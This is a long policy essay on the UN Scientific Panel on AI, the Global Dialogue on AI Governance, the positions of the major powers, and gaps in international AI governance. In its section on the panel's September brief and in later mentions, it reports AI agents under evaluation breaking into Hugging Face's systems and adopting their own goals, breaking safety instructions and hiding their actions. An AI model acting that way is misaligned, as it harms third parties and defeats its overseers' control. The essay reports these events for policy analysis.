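Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition describes AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, and leaves out the people who build them. The OECD's 2019 definition still referred to "human-defined objectives", but the OECD dropped those words in 2023. Salvaggio fears that policies based on the panel's report will fail to identify who is accountable. The definition does have this fault, but the panel wrote elsewhere in the report that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards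 and release, so a legislator who read past the definition would know whom to regulate.

### The other report that Bengio leads

Yoshua Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which is easy to confuse with the panel's work but grew out of a summit that the British government held in 2023.

| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
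| Writers | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |
| Political basis | A UN resolution open to all 193 member states | Backing from about 30 countries and several international organisations |
| Main reports | July 2026 (preliminary), then yearly from 2027 | January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them |

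The Safety Report has more specialists and a narrower subject, so it is the better source on the technical risks of advanced models. The UN panel also covers schools, farming and languages, and most of the world's governments had no part in the Safety Report. Neither has secured American support, and *TIME* reported in February 2026 that the United States had withheld its backing from the second Safety Report.

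Governments should not count the UN panel and the Safety Report as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads both, and the panel cites the report for some of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma and the finding that safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. His priorities may carry over too. At a session on the Safety Report in February, he named the rapid rise of autonomous AI agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Seven months later the UN panel made AI agents the subject of its first thematic brief, though events gave it good reason to do so.

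### A yearly report and a September brief

Even a yearly report can be out of date when it appears. The figures in the July report ran only to May. The panel reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. If reports were six years apart, as on the IPCC's schedule, it would grow about a thousandfold between them even at the slower rate, if the trend lasted that long.

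Thematic briefs are meant to fill the gap. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel published its brief on the breach on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. Its July report had relied mainly on laboratory evidence about AI systems that escape control. The panel's press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it had now coincided "in a real system, not a laboratory".

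The panel defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an autonomous system. People did stop these agents, and the panel drew the simple lesson that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity and the more worrying one that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

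This was remarkably fast for a UN body, but the speed meant less checking. Thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". The press release also comes close to the limit of the panel's mandate when it quotes Qinghua Lu, a panel member, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which is advice, although few people would disagree with it.

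### Information that companies choose to share

The panel summarises existing research. It has no laboratory or power to inspect, and companies do not have to answer its questions. The IPCC does no research of its own either, but its authors can use data from publicly run satellites and weather stations, whereas much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it.

Some outside organizations have more access to AI companies' data and models than the panel does. METR has examined Anthropic's internal data, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models. The panel can use what these organizations publish, but a company can still withhold details, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence.

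Defenders can reply that the panel could not have been created with a power to inspect. The United States opposed even a body that only reads research and writes reports, and American companies hold much of the evidence. The panel can also describe what evidence is missing. At the launch, Ressa said that official statisticians and independent evaluators should have access to usage data, with privacy protections, and Bengio called for more research outside the companies. These are good proposals, but the panel cannot carry them out, and describing the missing evidence is much less useful than having it. The panel can say little about whether a particular new model is safe to release beyond what the developer has disclosed.

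### Breadth or depth

American and Chinese institutions produced nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2025, but nationals of the two countries hold four of the panel's 40 seats. Counting by nationality understates the panel's links to the places where companies build AI. Hoda Heidari of Iran and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia, for example, both teach at American universities. Forty people is a small panel for so wide a subject. Its seven working groups average about six members each, and a single group covers cybersecurity, biological misuse and the environment.

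Geographical balance has scientific as well as political value. The panel reported that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Researchers who work only in English are unlikely to find such errors, and most studies of AI's effects come from rich countries. The panel is therefore well designed to assess how AI affects people around the world, but less so to judge the most advanced systems. The resolution allows it to bring in outside specialists. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the panel might set up a procedure for doing so, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

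### How independent is the panel?

Oweke describes the argument over the panel's independence from governments as one between rich and poor countries. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Both sides wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance, yet four members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. These members know the industry, but their employers have an interest in the panel's findings.

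At the June briefing, the EU asked how the panel manages such conflicts in practice and how it keeps members' employers out of its internal deliberations. Members must declare conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms. They also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The resolution requires donations to be made public, but not members' conflict-of-interest declarations.

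The panel's funding has also caused trouble. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. These ties make it easier for a government to dismiss a finding it dislikes, although they do not show that anyone changed a finding, and the panel criticised the companies fairly bluntly. Regular funding from the UN budget would reduce this problem, but the UN has been short of cash because member states pay late.

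Governments also tried to protect the panel from rivalry between UN agencies. They asked for its secretariat to be supported from across the UN system, rather than giving it to the UN's digital office alone. In practice, the head of that office coordinates the secretariat, and his staff handle its fundraising and publicity. The people who help with drafting come from the United Nations University and answer to the panel on content.

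### Should the panel be allowed to recommend?

A journalist at the launch said that the IPCC had spent its early years describing climate change and that "it didn't work". Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as the arguments over IPCC summaries had shown. The political work belongs to the Global Dialogue. Ressa added that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it makes no recommendations.

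Not all governments seem to have accepted this division. In June the Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and Brazil also expected recommendations. A small country without AI experts may get little practical help from a report that describes a danger without recommending a response.

The design is right on the main point, however, which is that governments do not have to approve the panel's summary by consensus. If they did, as they do with the IPCC's, the United States or China could block any sentence about its own companies. Governments gave up that control in exchange for speed, but this also makes it easier for them to ignore the findings. The best remedy is probably for the panel to assess policies as the IPCC does, by setting out what each option would cost and how much risk it would remove.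 One of its planned briefs covers how well governance instruments work, on which it has found little evidence so far. Others are to cover child safety and the environment, and perhaps the use of AI in courts and financial markets.

The panel will present its first full annual report at the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments may then reconsider the panel's terms when they review the Compact in the session that opens that September. They could require members' declarations of interest to be public and let the panel send companies formal requests for data. A company could still refuse, but the panel could publish the refusal.

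## Who takes part in UN decisions and where governments disagree

Publishing an AI company's refusal to share its data might embarrass the company, but only a government with authority over it can force it to hand the data over. For most leading developers, that government is the United States or China, which together have two of the 193 votes in the General Assembly.

### Membership, legitimacy and power

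Universal membership, legitimacy and the power to change what developers do are different things, but supporters of a larger UN role often treat them as one. The UN clearly has universal membership, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

A body is legitimate when people have good reason to accept its decisions, even those they dislike. Universal membership helps, because it is hard to defend a rule to people who had no part in making it. But governments hold the seats, and many of them do not answer to their people. When the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026, Mali's minister spoke for a general who had taken power in a coup. Legitimacy also depends on competence. Patients trust a medicines regulator mainly because its staff know how to test medicines.

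Power over developers has other sources, such as the law of the country where a company operates, control of the chips it needs, and the size of the market it wants to sell to. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the US government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. No UN body has even a voluntary arrangement of this kind.

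### How unequal the influence is

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the AI Advisory Body's 2024 report, is the source of the widely quoted figure that 118 countries are outside the major international discussions on AI governance. The body chose seven non-UN initiatives dating from 2019 to 2024 and checked which countries had endorsed or joined each one. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were in all seven, and 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, were in none.

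People use the count to make broader claims than it supports. It leaves out regional initiatives and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every country adopted. It also treats every signature alike, although a country that signs a declaration written by others may have hardly more influence than one that did not take part. China was missing from most of the seven initiatives, yet it has considerable influence in AI.

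The concentration of computing power and models is a better guide to who can change what developers do. The table combines the Scientific Panel's figures with General Assembly votes.

| | Votes | Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | Notable AI models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 75% | 59 (55%) |
| China | 1 | 15% | 35 (33%) |
| Everyone else | 191 | about 10% | 13 (12%) |

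These figures are approximate, because some operators keep their clusters secret and researchers decide which models count as notable, but no plausible correction would reverse the pattern. At the Dialogue, Saudi Arabia's communications minister put the share of the two leading countries at 90% and asked whether the UN accepted such a future for its other members.

### Should governments decide alone?

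UN members have argued for over twenty years about whether governments alone should make digital policy (the multilateral model) or share the work with companies, engineers and civil society. The argument began with the Internet. At the time of the 2005 Tunis summit, the American government supervised ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the Internet's domain names. Many governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take over, but the United States refused. Part of the compromise was the Internet Governance Forum, which has no power to make decisions.

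The dispute resumed in Dubai in 2012, when 89 states signed a revised ITU treaty on telecommunications. Another 55, including the United States and the members of the EU, did not sign, partly because they feared the treaty would give governments more control over the Internet. In 2016 the United States handed its supervision of ICANN to ICANN's own community of companies, engineers and users, in which governments mostly advise.

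Those who favour the multilateral model argue that public policy is the business of states, and that open meetings favour those who can afford to travel to them, often large companies and well-funded campaign groups from rich countries. Their opponents reply that the people who run networks understand them best, and that a purely governmental body would give governments that practise censorship a vote on the future of their critics' websites. Both complaints are fair, but governments also tend to prefer whichever model suits them. The United States, for example, had less reason to want a UN body in charge while American companies and engineers were running most of the Internet.

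In December 2025, governments used the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society to decide the future of the Internet Governance Forum, whose mandate was running out. The General Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments made the Forum permanent and created no intergovernmental body to run the Internet. Supporters of open participation secured a forum they value, and the other side could presumably accept this because the Forum still has no power over states.

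Speakers at the Global Dialogue wanted to apply these lessons to AI. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and human rights groups, recommended the Internet's open processes as a model, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine transcript of the second day. However, open discussion is less likely to produce rules that all AI developers follow. Network operators follow common technical standards largely because a network that ignores them cannot connect to the others, but an AI developer that ignores a safety standard can still sell its product.

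Companies and campaigners may speak at the Global Dialogue, but two ambassadors chair it, and only governments will negotiate the conclusions due in 2027.

### Two days in Geneva

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in the same resolution. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue's first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first.

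Delegates discussed four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the divide between countries that have AI and those that do not, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights. Ministers also gave national statements, and the second day included a "Dialogue of Dialogues" about how the many forums on AI could work together.

The co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 from over 100. These counts may differ because some organisers counted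 registrations and others counted the people who came. The figure of 163 delegations is probably the safest, since the UN's website also uses it.

By any of the higher counts, the meeting was far more inclusive than its predecessors. If 118 countries had joined none of the AI Advisory Body's seven initiatives, then even if all 75 that had joined at least one came to Geneva, about 88 of the 163 delegations must have come from the other 118.

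### What Guterres asked for

Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities, which appear in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, the transcript of the first day:

- **Safety:** common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for testing them. Guterres also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can reach, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human.
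- **Red lines:** people, not machines, must make high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. (The Chinese news agency Xinhua's report, Yang (2026), in *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, lists this priority as "human rights", which was its main subject.)
- **Capacity:** a network of training centres, for which more than 20 states had already nominated institutions, and a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power.
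- **Transparency:** public figures on the carbon, water and land that AI companies use, and renewable power for every data centre by 2030.

Guterres's proposals under the transparency priority were surprisingly narrow. They concerned electricity and water, although the Scientific Panel had just reported that governments mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. The call for common testing methods was closer to the panel's concern, but it didn't set a date or name a body to do the work.

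### Where delegates agreed, and what they left out

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed. First, AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it. Second, large divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them needs investment. Third, governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life. Fourth, no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

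Hardly anyone could object to these points, which limits their value. They omit common tests for advanced systems and ways to keep those systems under human control, though both were prominent in the panel's report and in Guterres's speech. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University.

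Military AI was outside the mandate, but Guterres still called for a ban on "killer robots". EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the national statements offered very little on where governments might prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five coalitions of campaign groups, argues that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part and that governments rarely talked directly with anyone else. Richardson's notes as an attendee, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026), record African delegates' complaint that their experts are often refused visas for such meetings.

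### The United States

The American government opposes global governance of AI in principle. It had already voted against the members of the Scientific Panel when the head of the White House science office explained its reasons in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance and accused the Dialogue by name of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", five months before its first full session. He argued that AI rules should be local because countries have different needs, and that central control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny. He also argued that attention to speculative risks would protect established companies and cut developing countries off from the benefits of AI.

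Kratsios described international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of national self-determination. The Dialogue could be called symbolic, but it hardly threatens self-determination, since nobody there can order a state to do anything. The warning about established companies is stronger, because large firms find it easier to comply with costly rules. The United States also has a commercial interest in its position. In the same speech, Kratsios promoted a programme to export American chips, models and data centres, with finance for developing countries that buy them.

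In practice, US opposition is only partial. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. The United States also took part in Geneva, although it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, rather than a minister. According to Richardson, Strickland asked governments to treat industry as a full partner because companies often understand AI development better than officials do. Companies often do have this advantage, but it is also a reason for officials to learn more.

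### China and its new organisation

China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance. China's ambassador in Geneva asked the UN to focus on building capacity in poorer countries (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). The ambassador defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". This definition appeals to governments that depend on foreign technology and want to keep both Chinese and American suppliers. It also suits Chinese companies that want to sell to them.

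Zambia spoke for a group of countries, led by Zambia and China, that promotes AI capacity-building. The group urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law, a phrase that China and its partners often use for sanctions and export controls. It also wanted foreign developers to obey the laws of every country where people use their products, especially on "data and information security". Governments could use such a rule to protect medical records, but also to stop chatbots from discussing a massacre.

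China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. President Xi Jinping opened the conference in person, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

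The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs invites every country to join WAICO and describes it as a platform for trust and cooperation. Soon after proposing it, the ministry said it hoped WAICO and the Global Dialogue would reinforce each other. That could happen if WAICO paid for training and computing power that the UN cannot afford. But if China considered the UN the main channel, it would not have needed to found a separate organisation in its largest city. WAICO would give China much more influence over the agenda than its one seat among 193 at the UN does.

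The United States also leads a group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. By the summer it had 24 signatories, including the EU. El Salvador joined shortly before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. Its vice-president mentioned joining as an achievement in Geneva, so the government evidently saw no conflict between belonging to an American-led group and co-chairing a UN forum.

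### The European Union and the Group of 77

The EU wants the Dialogue to start from independent science and to involve everyone with a stake. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), EU representative Roberto Viola warned of a race to the bottom in which developers pursue technical advances "at any cost". He argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that trust needs safeguards grounded in human rights law. The EU also offered to share its experience with risk-based rules. The offer was less persuasive because the EU had just postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the delay may also show that it is willing to correct a law that proved hard to apply.

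The Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for 134 developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wants permanent, funded support for universities and regulators, technology transfer, and a Dialogue that connects countries with practical help. It argues that a country without electricity, data or trained officials can neither benefit from AI nor regulate it. The group will judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, finance and technology. It also insists that member states stay "at the centre" of the process, a position closer to the multilateral model than the EU's.

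The complaint that help is scattered is well founded. At the Dialogue, UN agencies presented a survey of their own AI capacity-building work, which covered 623 initiatives by 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of the initiatives, or 14%, involved more than one body.

The EU and the Group of 77 differ most clearly on human rights. EJIL: Talk! notes that the group's statement does not contain the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom". Yet Uruguay, whose diplomat read out the statement, called in its own statement for AI grounded in international human rights law. A statement for 134 governments can include only what none of them will block, so readers can infer little from it about any one member's views. Japan's statement also left out human rights, so the divide is not simply between rich and poor countries.

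Governments' positions are closest on access to AI. The United States and China both want other countries to adopt AI, and each would prefer that they adopt its own. The Group of 77 wants to obtain AI on terms it can afford. EJIL: Talk! describes universal access as the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver real commitments. That seems right, but such commitments would do little to reduce the most serious dangers, because a cheap and widely available model is not necessarily safe.

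### Companies and civil society

Business groups also put adoption first. AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks governments to close gaps in infrastructure and skills and to widen access to computing power and data. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Dialogue that 27% of people in the global North use AI, compared with 15% in the South, and that the gap is growing, according to Richardson. Smith also said that governance had fallen behind the technology and called for rules that are compatible across borders. Companies benefit from both requests, since wider access brings them customers and compatible rules reduce the need to prove the same thing to regulators in each country. Users could benefit too if the common standard is demanding.

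Civil society groups see governance primarily as a question of rights. The five coalitions want companies and governments to assess a system's effects on human rights before using it, because compensation cannot undo some harms. They also want bans on certain uses and a way for people to challenge decisions that machines make about them. Their report gives reasons that governments with other priorities tend to overlook. For example, people who are offline are largely missing from AI training data, so an Internet connection alone would not give them systems that work well for them.

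The coalitions ask governments to make precaution the baseline for all AI. This goes too far if it means that a clinic must wait for proof of safety before using a tool that already outperforms its overworked staff. The coalitions are also unelected, so they can't claim to speak for the public as a democratic government can. But they have some support among governments. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, also asked for AI governance based on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

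### Would a deal between two countries matter more?

The United States and China, the two governments with most of the power, held their own talks on AI while 163 delegations prepared for another meeting. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said there was agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

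The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would extend their countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to Voice of America (2026).

The incident channel may be the most useful result. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Such a channel needs no treaty or agreement about values, but it does not make these incidents less likely.

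In theory, the case for putting a bilateral deal first is strong. The two governments could require tests from nearly every leading developer and ease each other's fear of losing a race, neither of which a unanimous vote by the other 191 states would achieve.

The actual talks have not come close to this. The two governments have not published a shared definition of a guardrail, a list of the systems it would apply to, or a way to check compliance. To verify a limit on training by tracking advanced chips, they would also need the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines essential to producing them, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips. The two governments might also agree on rules that protect their lead, such as limits on everyone else's access to chips.

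A serious US–China agreement would do more to change the behaviour of leading developers than anything the Global Dialogue can produce, but the two countries have not reached one yet. Governments can pursue both, because the Dialogue occupies only a few dozen diplomats in Geneva or New York and does not prevent the two presidents from meeting. If the two powers did reach a deal, other countries could use the Dialogue to ask what it contains, whether both sides are keeping it, and how it affects them.

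### Is the Dialogue only talk?

In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* warned that the first session must not become "two days of scripted national statements". EJIL: Talk! similarly remarks that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues". Much of the session did consist of scripted national statements. The moderators held speakers to a few minutes each and cut off the foreign minister of the Republic of Congo. On the second afternoon, the chairs closed the ministers' session while some governments were still waiting to speak, and apologised to them.

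Some delegates made the same criticism in their speeches. Algeria's minister said that principles are not enough without mechanisms and measurable progress, and the prime minister of Eswatini asked for rules that someone can audit. Participants in a later discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues also found the debate abstract, though several thought it gave governments in the global South their first real chance to influence AI governance.

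In the Dialogue's defence, governments could agree on it by consensus largely because they created it only for discussion. The American delegation would not have accepted a meeting with power over American companies. Discussion can also prepare for practical work. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concedes that the process cannot bind the United States or China, but argues that it can help other countries make their rules compatible. It cites Costa Rica's proposal for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. According to a UN transcript, a speaker in the session on safe AI made a similar proposal and added that countries with few specialists should be able to phase in the elements.

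Such work would be useful. Suppose a chatbot in Costa Rica tells several patients to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. If Kenya's health ministry uses the same incident categories as Costa Rica, it can find the report and check whether Kenyan hospitals use the same chatbot. Neither country needs permission from the developer's government. This would not make an advanced model safer before release, but it might help countries prevent further injuries sooner after the first one.

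The critics are therefore right that the first Dialogue changed nothing about how companies build AI, but it is too early to call the process useless because its main task is still to come. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to chair the second session, in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They must hold consultations for governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact.

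Agreeing on common understandings is harder than writing the summary of the first session, which the chairs could issue in their own names. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes agreement more difficult. Participants in a discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, so governments will have to decide whether to continue it. They will have little reason to do so if the common understandings merely repeat what everyone accepted in Geneva. An agreed form for reporting AI incidents would be a modest result, but a health ministry could start using it right away.

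## Which governance tasks no institution performs

Governments have not given any UN body the job of collecting reports of AI incidents and warning other countries. A common reporting form is of little use unless somebody does this. Dozens of organisations work on digital technology, but most study, advise or hold meetings, and hardly any can make a developer or a government act.

### Four questions to ask of each task

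An institutional gap is a governance task that no body is able to perform. Four questions help to find one:

- **Mandate:** have governments told the body to do this?
- **Membership:** does it include, or have a hold over, everyone whose cooperation the task needs?
- **Means:** does it have the money, staff, skills and information?
- **Authority:** can it make others act when they would rather not?

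Lacking just one of the things a task requires can prevent an institution from performing it. The Scientific Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly to assess AI risks, but it cannot access information that companies keep private. Some tasks require less. For example, a university can train officials without having power over anyone. A gap is also not always a fault. No institution licenses every AI model in the world, and few governments want one to.

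The table rates the bodies closest to each task, taken together. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Task | Closest bodies | Mandate | Membership | Means | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Scientific Panel, AI safety institutes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Setting standards | ITU, UNESCO, ISO and IEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Building capacity | ITU, UNESCO, UNCTAD, the UN's digital office | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed |
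| Sharing incident reports | OECD, national regulators | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Verifying compliance | AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Responding to emergencies | Security Council, national cyber agencies | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes |
| Providing remedy | National courts, the UN human rights office | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

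Standard-setting is the governance task that existing institutions cover best. The ITU's AI for Good programme has produced more than 400 AI-related standards, in areas such as multimedia, energy efficiency and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*. ISO and IEC, two federations of national standards bodies, write others. All of these are voluntary, but WTO rules require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a voluntary standard can end up in national law. There is still no agreed way to test whether an advanced model is dangerous. This is largely a scientific problem, which another committee would not solve.

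Several UN bodies can describe a problem but not fix it. UNESCO has helped more than seventy countries assess how ready they are to adopt and regulate AI, but a country that finds it has no trained regulators must look elsewhere for the money to hire some. UNCTAD advises on digital trade and supports the working group on data. The human rights office can report that a company has violated people's rights, but it cannot order compensation. The disarmament office runs workshops on the misuse of civilian AI but does not inspect developers.

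The institutions that could assess risks independently "remain embryonic", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The most capable are the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, mostly with the developer's consent. Ten members, including Kenya but not China, founded an international network of these institutes in 2024.

Whether an AI developer must report serious incidents depends on where it sells its products. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report them to its AI Office, but the office has no duty to share those reports with countries outside the EU, such as Kenya. The OECD collects incidents from around the world, but mainly from news coverage, so it misses those that companies have kept out of the news.

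The main recourse for people who have already suffered harm is a national court. If a foreign chatbot injures a patient in Nairobi, a Kenyan judge may order the developer to pay, but the order is hard to enforce if the developer has no office or bank account in Kenya.

### Representation, coordination and implementation

*Governing AI for Humanity*, by the United Nations' AI Advisory Body, classifies governance gaps differently. Representation gaps arise when countries have no part in decisions that affect them, like the 118 countries outside all seven initiatives the report examined. Coordination gaps arise when bodies work separately and create incompatible rules. Implementation gaps arise when nobody has the resources or the obligation to carry out what was promised.

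To show the lack of coordination, the AI Advisory Body listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI although they weren't written for it, 23 of which are legally binding. It also listed 29 documents that deal specifically with AI, none of which is binding. Law that predates AI can still matter. The Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, forbids a state to develop biological weapons whether or not it uses AI to do so.

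UN agencies also tend to deal with different national ministries, such as the telecommunications ministry for the ITU and the education ministry for UNESCO. A government can therefore take different positions on AI at different agencies without anyone in that government noticing.

The classification is useful for coordination, but "implementation" covers two problems that need different solutions. A donor could fund a regulator that cannot afford specialists, but only a government can give a regulator the right to see a company's test results.

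The AI Advisory Body said less about this second problem. It ranked possible international functions by how much power they require, from scanning research to enforcing norms, and put off those that require the most. Drawing on its consultations, it reasoned that states would first need treaty obligations and that the case for institutions to verify and enforce rules on AI had not yet been made. Others it consulted had wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth". The caution was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to defend after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

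### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat, and that the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography (newer methods that should withstand quantum computers) were unaffected.

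The two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of an AI safety institute. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that these private conversations began in the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

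Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December three American agencies announced "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately.

No treaty required the United States to tell other governments about the flaw. Under the voluntary norms of 2015, states should encourage people to report flaws responsibly and should share information about remedies. The American government arguably complied, because it publicly recommended the remedy while keeping the flaw secret. European law would not have helped either. Since September 2026, manufacturers selling digital products in the EU have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, but nobody is known to have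 exploited this one.

Britain's cyber security agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Governments without such channels presumably learned of it later, from the press release.

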